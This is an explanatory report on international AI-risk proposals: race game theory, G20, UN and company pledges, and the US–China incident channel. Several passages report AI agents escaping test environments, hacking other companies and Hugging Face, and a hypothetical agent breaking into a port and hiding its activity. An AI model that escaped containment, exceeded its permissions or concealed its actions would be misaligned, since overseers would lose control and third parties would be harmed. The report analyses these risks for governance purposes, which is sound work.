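# International proposals for reducing AI risk and where each falls short

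## The risks, the race and the questions to ask of any agreement

International proposals for reducing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are plans for countries to act together on dangers that no country can contain alone. Most of them concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Many also look ahead to superintelligence, AI substantially more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. The proposals range from voluntary common standards for companies and governments, or an open channel for reporting accidents, to far more ambitious measures, such as having inspectors count computer chips, banning the largest training runs or merging the leading projects into one.

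Governments have already taken some steps. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists OECD principles, a Council of Europe convention and a series of summits. Several countries, including Britain, the United States and Japan, have also founded AI safety or security institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. Many of these efforts rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles, and many researchers think they are too weak. National law alone is also limited, because the supply chain for AI chips crosses borders, the harm from an accident would too, and a government that fears a rival may neglect safety at home.

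### Four risks

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligence. It names four core risks, and most proposals target at least one of them.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. MIRI's researchers think this is the default result of building superintelligence soon and would probably end in human extinction. Misuse means that malicious or careless people cause a catastrophe with AI, for instance through a cyberattack or a new biological weapon. Conflict between states could follow if AI weakened nuclear deterrence and gave an advantage to whoever struck first. Concentration of power means that a government or a small group uses AI for surveillance, propaganda and policing until nobody can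 remove it from power.

These risks have different causes, so a proposal built for one may do nothing for another. A hotline between two capitals might prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding, but it would not change a laboratory's control over its own models. A ban on larger training runs does not stop a criminal from using a model that anyone can already download. Merging all frontier work into one project would end the race between projects but could worsen the concentration of power. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a halt would reduce several of the risks at once, but they concede that their plan opens some paths to authoritarian rule.

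The likelihood of the worst outcomes is a matter of judgement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. These answers are opinions about a technology that does not yet exist, and they mainly show that the worry is common in the field.

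### Why they race anyway

Many of the people leading the AI race fear how it could end. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Scher and colleagues quote both, along with Elon Musk, who says he is taking part because the race would go on without him.

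In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development if necessary. They said their employers do not slow down because each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), with a count of signatories by employer. About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist.

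The people racing to build AI are driven partly by fear of rivals and partly by what they expect to win. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), hopes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and worries that careful developers who abstain may leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Altman and Greg Brockman, writing for OpenAI in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also hold that commercial competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power. When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he said the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins", as ABC News reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

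### The race as a game

A simple game shows how this pressure works. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between racing and restraint without knowing the other's choice. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with A's first and B's second.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by showing restraint and 1 by racing. A therefore gets exactly 1 more by racing, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had shown restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the name to the AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

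An agreement can change the payoffs by penalizing racing. Let p be the probability that the other parties detect a racer, and F the size of the penalty they then impose, so that racing lowers a party's expected payoff by pF. Against a restrained rival, racing yields 4 − pF and restraint yields 3, so restraint is better only if pF is greater than 1. Against a racing rival, racing yields 1 − pF and restraint yields 0, which gives the same condition. The penalty must therefore exceed 2 if the chance of detection is 50%, and 10 if the chance is 10%, which is two and a half times the largest payoff in the game.

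For AI, both factors may be small. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists the reasons: developers can train models covertly and copy them easily, people may not recognise a dangerous capability until it exists, and no global authority can enforce a bargain between states. On F, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that no realistic commitment between states can outweigh a state's belief that its survival depends on winning.

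The same paper disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and so does *Against racing to AGI* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at human level across cognitive tasks.) Both question the payoff of 4 for racing against a restrained rival. A state that wins by rushing may lose control of what it has built, so winning alone could be worth less than mutual restraint. If that payoff is 2 and the others stay the same, A gets 3 by restraining against a restrained rival and only 2 by racing. Mutual restraint is then stable even without a penalty, because neither side gains by leaving it.

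Mutual racing is also stable, because a side that stops alone still drops from 1 to 0. To choose restraint, A needs enough assurance that B will restrain too. If A thinks B will restrain with probability q, restraint gives A an expected payoff of 3q, while racing gives 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is the better choice once q exceeds one half. This game is called a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

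It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to the side that held back. Including that harm would lower A's payoffs in the column where B races. If a catastrophe is about as likely with one racer as with two, both payoffs fall by the same amount and A would still prefer to race. But A may do best to hold back, even while B races, if a second racer makes a catastrophe much more likely.

The remedy therefore depends on which game the players believe they are in, and one player who doubts that they are in the better game is enough to make both race. Suppose A thinks a lone racer gets 2 while B thinks it gets 4. B then races whatever A does, and A, knowing this, races too. Trump's remark sounds like B's view.

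More detailed models support much of this. In a model by Roussel and colleagues, two states choose whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be. If they think it mild compared with losing to a rival, racing is the only stable outcome, especially when the two are nearly level. If they think it worse, mutual pausing becomes stable but requires trust, and if they think it very bad, both pause of their own accord. Under some conditions, the leader pauses while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The 15% figure rests on the same kind of expert opinion as the surveys, and two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence. Even so, they and their co-authors concede that the conditions for a pause currently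 look narrow.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose over time how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, the firms always race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing themselves is. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

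In the pacing pattern, a leader that has run too far ahead of safety may pause without any agreement. The one-shot game with a prize of 4 doesn't allow for such a pause, yet something like it happened twice in 2026. OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In November, Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first stage of building its next model, until at least January, citing safety and security, according to Lotz in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Companies can therefore restrain themselves unilaterally, but a delay of weeks or months is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the race, and it is weak evidence that a company would stay behind a rival for years.

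### Terms for limits and checks

Much of the debate relies on a few technical terms. Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into training a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Because chips differ, analysts often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia.

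An H100 can perform very roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a number format common in AI training. Sixteen of them, running at half their top speed, would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute or chip capacity above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a model carries wider risks. Proposals for international agreements mostly set lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found figures from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Regulators like to use compute as a measure because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because chips are physical objects that few firms can make.

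A fixed compute threshold permits more dangerous models every year, because algorithmic progress (improvement in methods) lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. AI now does part of the research behind that progress. Some proposals would have governments review the threshold annually, while other researchers want it revised as often as every couple of months.

Verification is how parties check whether others are keeping an agreement. Enforcement is what they do to a party that breaks it, or to an outsider that undermines it. In the game above, verification raises p and enforcement supplies F. In a trust dilemma, verification can largely sustain an agreement without enforcement, because it gives each side grounds to believe that the other is restraining itself.

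### Five questions

Scholars often sort proposals by the kind of institution they would create. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies and groups them into seven models. These bodies would build scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does; build political consensus and set norms; coordinate national policy; enforce standards or restrictions; respond to emergencies; conduct joint research; or share benefits or access. The grouping shows what each body would do, but not whether that work would address the risk. Five questions help to settle that.

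1. Who must join? Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would buy perhaps a couple of years before the next developer arrived. The required membership also depends on the risk: two governments can agree not to provoke each other, but misuse may need only one supplier outside the agreement.

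2. What does the agreement limit, and is that the cause of the risk? In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. A rule that began to apply when a company released a model to the public would have come too late.

3. Can the other parties see a breach in time? Here the measure is breakout time, the time a party would need to reach the forbidden result after it starts to violate the agreement. If inspectors need six months to notice and the violator needs three, detection is certain and useless.

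4. What happens to the violator? The condition on pF assumes that the penalty still hurts when it arrives. A state that already controls superintelligence might shrug off sanctions, and one that has lost control of it has worse problems. Most of the force of a penalty must therefore fall before the violator succeeds.

5. Who holds the power that the agreement creates? Somebody has to set the threshold, read the inspectors' reports and decide when a restriction ends. Inspections can expose commercial and military secrets. Fudenberg and Koh note the complaint that government intervention may chiefly protect the companies already in front, and a body strong enough to stop every other developer could itself become the concentration of power that some of the proposals set out to prevent.

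## Voluntary standards through the G20, the UN and the AI companies

The least demanding way for countries to act together is to agree on common standards and trust each government and company to keep them. Such agreements are the easiest to sign because they take little power from anyone, and governments and companies signed several in the second half of 2026. Britain wants to make another the centrepiece of its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union that works by consensus and makes no binding law.

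### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI could be nearing a point at which its development involves little or no human work. He called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, named after the city where G20 leaders will meet on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails for it:

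1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

A developer could start on disclosure and independent checks tomorrow, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that AI will stay under control. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute had just told Burnham this in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times article *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute told him that current safety methods have "significant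 limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. A developer that signs up to the guardrail on control is therefore either promising something it cannot deliver or reserving the right to decide that its own methods are good enough.

The guardrail on independent checks is also vague. Burnham did not say whether the experts who "can check" a developer would see a model before the company starts using it internally, or what should follow if they find the risks too high. The compact so far has no deadline or fine, whereas the domestic cybersecurity law his office promised in the same announcement would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that cut corners.

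The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked the AI companies to work with it. But the announcement did not name any government that had agreed to support the compact, and the Manchester summit is almost a year away, which is a long time to wait if the tipping point is as close as he says.

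### What G20 ministers have already agreed

Under the American presidency of the G20, ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and released the *Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) on 2 September. They urge each member to write its own rules and "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, though they leave room for international discussion. The statement covers public services, training, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. It repeatedly endorses "secure and trustworthy" AI but contains nothing about frontier models or losing control of them. The ministers affirm that consumers will choose between models through free competition.

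The ministers also endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). The principles call for governments to apply existing sector rules where they can, write new ones only to fill gaps, and consider the drawbacks of adopting a technology late. International cooperation is to be voluntary. This is close to what the United States, the host, wanted. It had pressed members to avoid new AI rules, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called the result "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026).

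Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, but the chair cannot overrule a member. The G20 works by consensus, so the government that wants the least has the most bargaining power, and on AI safety that is currently the United States. Any compact that all members sign will need wording the White House can accept.

The Carolina Principles allow new regulation for "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address, and a system that breaks out of its own safety test is a good candidate. In the ministerial statement, members also encourage one another to advance the science of measuring AI, which could include common tests for dangerous capabilities. These two passages leave some room for a compact, though it would probably deal with test methods and reporting formats. Extending it to what a company must do when a model fails would be harder.

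China has a different objection, which is about where standards should be set. Jiang Chenghua, a vice-minister of commerce, told the Chapel Hill meeting that China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Jiang also defended open-source development as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. Yicai described the ministers' statement as preparation for the December leaders' summit in Miami, so the leaders will start from a text about innovation and sovereignty.

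### The UN in September 2026

The language was much stronger three weeks after Chapel Hill, when the UN General Assembly opened. On Monday 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, forty experts whose panel UN members created to assess the evidence, warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". The warning came after a summer in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthony Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, records the week day by day.

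Aguirre also mentions a declaration that day by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, that AI must stay under human control. The President of the Republic of Finland published the declaration as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It had 22 signatures at launch but from only 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives the figure as 20 countries. By the next day, 21 countries and the Commission had signed, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

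The signatories ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

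That last request goes further towards verification than anything in the Manchester guardrails, but a government can keep a promise to explore an institution without ever creating one. The testing request also has a gap. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so to prevent it, evaluators would have had to examine the test environment before the company ran the agents in it.

A bigger weakness is that the United States, China and Britain were not among the signatories at launch. The first two are home to most of the companies whose models the call is about. Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye, all G20 members, did sign, 19 days after the G20's ministers had called for national sovereignty over the same technology. A government can support both texts without contradicting itself, which suggests that neither requires much.

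On Tuesday President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. The next day, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for something close to global regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reports and secure channels for sharing them (*OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, ABC News, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common tests for misuse and loss of control (*For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created*, ABC News, 2026).

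At the same session, Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised that the G20 would seek a single set of global standards. The American science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming a "clique" that forces other countries to take sides. The two leading AI powers therefore had different reasons to distrust a British plan. Neither has refused all coordination, since they announced bilateral talks on AI that same month. Standards that need no new institution might avoid the American objection, but they would lack the body most likely to check compliance.

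### What the companies have promised

Altman and Amodei both told the Security Council that their companies would slow down if they saw a threat. ABC News pointed out that both companies had released new models in the week since their leaders first called for pacing. Those releases may have been safe, but the promise is weak because each company decides for itself when it needs to slow down.

Promises that companies make jointly with governments may be firmer than those they make alone. On 9 November six governments (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Prime Minister of Canada published. They committed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard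 format in a shared public repository. This is the most practical commitment in any of the autumn's texts, because outsiders can see whether the results appear. The published list of signatories did not include Google or any Chinese company.

The Paris signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This promise is only as demanding as the standards themselves, so a company based where the government has set none can comply without doing anything.

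The American companies' closest equivalent to such standards is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which they agreed with the White House in September. The White House task force now expects them to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees a month later. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (2026), adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses these deadlines.

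LaCasse mainly discusses the Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed in early December. King Charles III had invited the companies to Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the text. The ten principles commit developers to AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control. They also cover fairness, dignity and the environment. It is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. The signatories include Google and Nvidia, the leading chip designer, but outsiders would struggle to check whether a company follows a principle as broad as honesty by design.

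Governments and companies made similar pledges at earlier summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. However, each company set its own limit and could later change it.

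The Seoul companies also promised to be open about their safety work. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking that promise by waiting weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro's release in March to publish details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments. No body had the authority to decide who was right, so the dispute went unresolved.

Later summits did not fill that gap. The United States and Britain declined to sign even a general declaration in Paris in February 2025, and the New Delhi summit a year later focused more on AI's economic and social benefits than on catastrophic risk.

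### Red lines, a Chinese-led organisation and a binding convention

Some of these weaknesses come from vague wording, and one remedy is to agree on a few precise prohibitions. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. The campaign's examples include AI systems that copy themselves without human approval and AI control of nuclear weapons. A ban on self-copying is easier to test than a phrase like "a force for good", because evaluators can at least try to check whether a model can copy itself to another machine. But the signatories left governments the hard task of choosing the lines and deciding how to enforce them. The Manchester summit will take place eleven months after their deadline.

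China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. It aims to coordinate rules and share AI's benefits, especially with developing countries. This could attract governments that see Western safety standards as a way to keep them behind. Jiang told the G20 meeting that President Xi wants a global framework with broad consensus. As a safety measure, the organisation falls short because it would mainly address unequal access, which is not one of the four core risks. China's preference for open models is also hard to reconcile with reporting and correcting failures, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

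A binding treaty on AI does exist: the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. States that ratify the convention must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must report to one another on how they do so. The United States, Britain and the European Union all signed it.

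The convention is legally binding, but its drafters secured wide support by leaving out some of the most dangerous matters. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, provided these respect international law and democratic institutions. It also exempts research on systems not yet in use, unless testing could interfere with the rights the convention protects. Even if every country ratified it, a state racing to build superintelligence as a security project could therefore claim an exemption for most of the work.

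### Could reports and tests change the race?

In the race game of the previous section, an agreement works only if the expected penalty for racing is greater than 1. The voluntary texts fall well short of that. Suppose independent evaluators catch every breach and the resulting embarrassment lowers a racer's payoff by 0.5. Racing against a restrained rival still yields 3.5, compared with 3 for restraint. Even that penalty would not apply to racing itself, because none of the autumn's texts makes racing a breach. A company could report every incident within the hour and publish every test result while still building more capable models as fast as it can.

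Supporters of voluntary standards reasonably reply that states can't write binding rules about things they don't know how to measure. A treaty that restricts models above some level of danger needs a test for that level, evaluators whom companies are used to letting in, and a common format for reports. The Paris repository and the standards from the AI Security Institute could supply all of these. Shared tests might also convince governments that a country that raced alone would probably lose control of what it built. Governments would then see the race as a trust dilemma, in which assurance can replace penalties.

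The events of 2026 give this reply some support. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test, which gave governments a shared fact to work from. By September, the leaders of 20 countries were citing AI systems that get around testing safeguards and gain access to real-world systems. But Trump and Kratsios knew about the same incident and drew the opposite conclusion. For now, better information seems to persuade the governments that were already worried, most of which do not lead in AI.

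Companies may also stop supplying the facts, because they can lose less by hiding an incident than by disclosing it. Suppose a company loses 10 in business and public trust if it discloses an incident, and the same 10 if it hides the incident and the truth comes out. If the chance of discovery is 60%, a company that hides the incident loses only 6 on average. Without an extra penalty, an honest company loses more on average than a dishonest rival whenever discovery is less than certain. A fine of 7 for concealment would reverse this by raising the average loss from hiding to 60% of 17, or 10.2.

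That is a much smaller demand than a limit on development, and it needs no world body. Any government can require incident reports from companies that sell in its territory and fine those that hide incidents, as Britain intends to do for cyberattacks on essential services. Aguirre wants countries to go further and shut companies out of their markets if they fail basic safety requirements. A group of large economies that did this together could partly enforce the Manchester standards even without American consent. They would have less influence over a company that kept its most capable model in-house to speed up its own research, because that model would not be on sale and foreign governments would have little way to find out what it could do.

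## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel

Neither the United States nor China signed the autumn's declarations on frontier AI, but in September 2026 they made a small agreement to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to open a line for telling each other when something goes wrong. The agreement includes the two most important countries for any AI pact, but it doesn't restrict what either of them can build.

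### What they agreed in September

US and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that meeting as "setting up the table" and says no concrete cooperation followed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that more than two years passed without further official talks while incidents involving frontier systems multiplied. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

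On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, as ABC News reported in *Bessent* (2026). The US kept its chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

Xi's state visit to Washington ended five days later, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The text from China's State Council is almost the same, except that it schedules the exchange "in November"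 and uses "AI" instead of "SI" throughout.

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", including today's systems. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term. But China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also wrote "AI" in its list of results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The difference is probably cosmetic, though a reluctant official could argue that a failure of an ordinary model was not an "SI incident".

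A bigger problem is that neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody knows what would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. A week after the summit, Brown's Axios article, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026), still described the system as something the United States was going to propose. The two presidents seem to have agreed to have a channel but put off deciding how it would be used.

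### Testing practices, guardrails and human control

Bessent gave a fuller description in a speech in New York on 10 November, summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgment in command of the technology, and set up a direct line so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. Bessent gave no start date for the line and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

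The exchange of testing practices may be the more useful half, because it doesn't require anyone to admit that something went wrong. If American and Chinese evaluators looked for the same warning signs in the same way, their governments would at least mean the same thing by "a dangerous model". But each country could know how the other tests its models without knowing the results. Bessent also spoke only of tests before release, and a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

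Bessent added that he would join Trump in Shenzhen the following week for another meeting with Xi. The two presidents had spoken differently about controlling AI at their September summit in Washington. That morning, Trump posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice, and said that both he and China wanted to leave AI as it was. Hours later, standing next to Trump, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

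Neither phrase commits anyone to much. The Justice Department enforces American law, which would do little about a Chinese model. Human control is a goal, but Xi did not say how a state would show that it had met that goal. Any government could claim human control of a system that its own officials command.

Bessent's wording in November about keeping human judgment in command is closer to Xi's than to Trump's, but just as general. The two countries have been more specific before. In November 2024, the White House stated in writing that Xi and President Biden wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

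### An incident, step by step

The channel exists for incidents that one country could mistake for a deliberate attack by the other. For example, some of the AI agents an American company is testing might escape onto the internet, go looking for computing power and break into the control network of a Chinese port, though nobody ordered them to. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that AI-enabled cyber incidents "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation" when the major powers already distrust each other.

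The company has to notice the intrusion first, which is hard because agents that can leave a locked test environment, as OpenAI's did in July, may also be able to hide their activity. If the port's engineers find the agents before the company does, the American call will be a reply to an accusation, and Beijing will have less reason to believe it.

Suppose the company discovers the incident on Sunday night. It must then tell Washington, although, as the previous section showed, a company often loses less by hiding an incident than by disclosing it. The law may not require it to report quickly. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 15-day reports go to a state emergency office that has no direct means of contacting Beijing.

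Suppose the White House learns that an American model has broken into a Chinese port's computer systems. Officials must decide whether the break-in counts as an incident, and some will not want to call China. A call would reveal that an American model can get into Chinese infrastructure, and it might expose a software flaw that an intelligence agency hoped to keep for itself.

Calling is worthwhile for the United States if brM is greater than C, where r is the chance that China discovers the break-in and mistakes it for an attack, M is the damage that would follow, b is the chance that a call prevents the mistake, and C is the harm from admitting what happened. If r is 20%, b is 50% and M is 100, then brM is 10, so the United States should call if the harm from admitting it is below 10.

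If the agents escape their test but never leave the company's own data centre, China has almost no chance of finding out, so r and the benefit of calling are both close to zero. Yet this escape might be an equally alarming sign that developers are losing control. The channel will therefore mostly carry news that the other side was likely to discover anyway.

If Washington does call, someone in Beijing has to answer, confirm that the caller is genuine, and reach both the port and any commander already planning a response. Confirming the caller is harder now that AI can imitate a voice. The person who answers may not believe that an American AI acted by itself, because a spy agency would say the same thing after a failed operation. Once both governments accept this explanation for accidents, either could use it as an excuse for attacks.

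Finally, to remove the agents, the port needs the addresses they are working from, the passwords they stole and the flaw they used. The United States may hesitate to share details that could help China find American spies. Defenders can also face unintended obstacles. Roytburg reports that Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that the company's team had tried to use closed American models against OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked it, so the team used an open Chinese model instead.

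A warning depends on five steps: noticing, reporting, calling, answering and acting. If each step works 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five work only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If each works 95% of the time, all five work 77% of the time. Drills and an agreed list of reportable incidents could therefore help a good deal, even if no step became perfect.

### The hotline, the rules at sea and the unanswered phone

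Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The Moscow–Washington hotline was actually a teleprinter link. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set it up in a memorandum of 20 June 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The memorandum also required each government to keep the link working continuously and ensure that messages reached its leader promptly.

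President Johnson used the hotline in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces had attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, and American aircraft took off towards it. Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt's president. Both messages are in the State Department's documentary history, *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Johnson knew what the aircraft were doing, had nothing to hide and gained by speaking first. If a company loses track of its AI agents, its government may not know what they are doing, may have something to hide and may not gain by speaking first.

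The Incidents at Sea agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 25 May 1972, went further because it set rules for captains to follow before anything went wrong. It barred them from simulating attacks on the other side's ships or obstructing its formations. The navies also had to exchange information about collisions and meet every year to review the agreement. Some confrontations still occurred (Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988), but the annual review gave each navy a regular chance to raise complaints. The AI channel has no rules of conduct so far. It would need something like a shared standard for isolating agents during dangerous tests, so that either side could call about a breach of known rules.

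An AI incident may also be visible to only one company, whereas both crews know about a collision at sea. A duty to exchange information would therefore be less effective for AI unless someone could check compliance.

Communication between the American and Chinese militaries has a worse record. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's Asia coordinator, said in 2021 that the few times the United States had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In August 2022 China's foreign ministry cancelled several sets of military talks, including those on safety at sea, to protest against US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The two presidents did not agree to restore the talks until November 2023.

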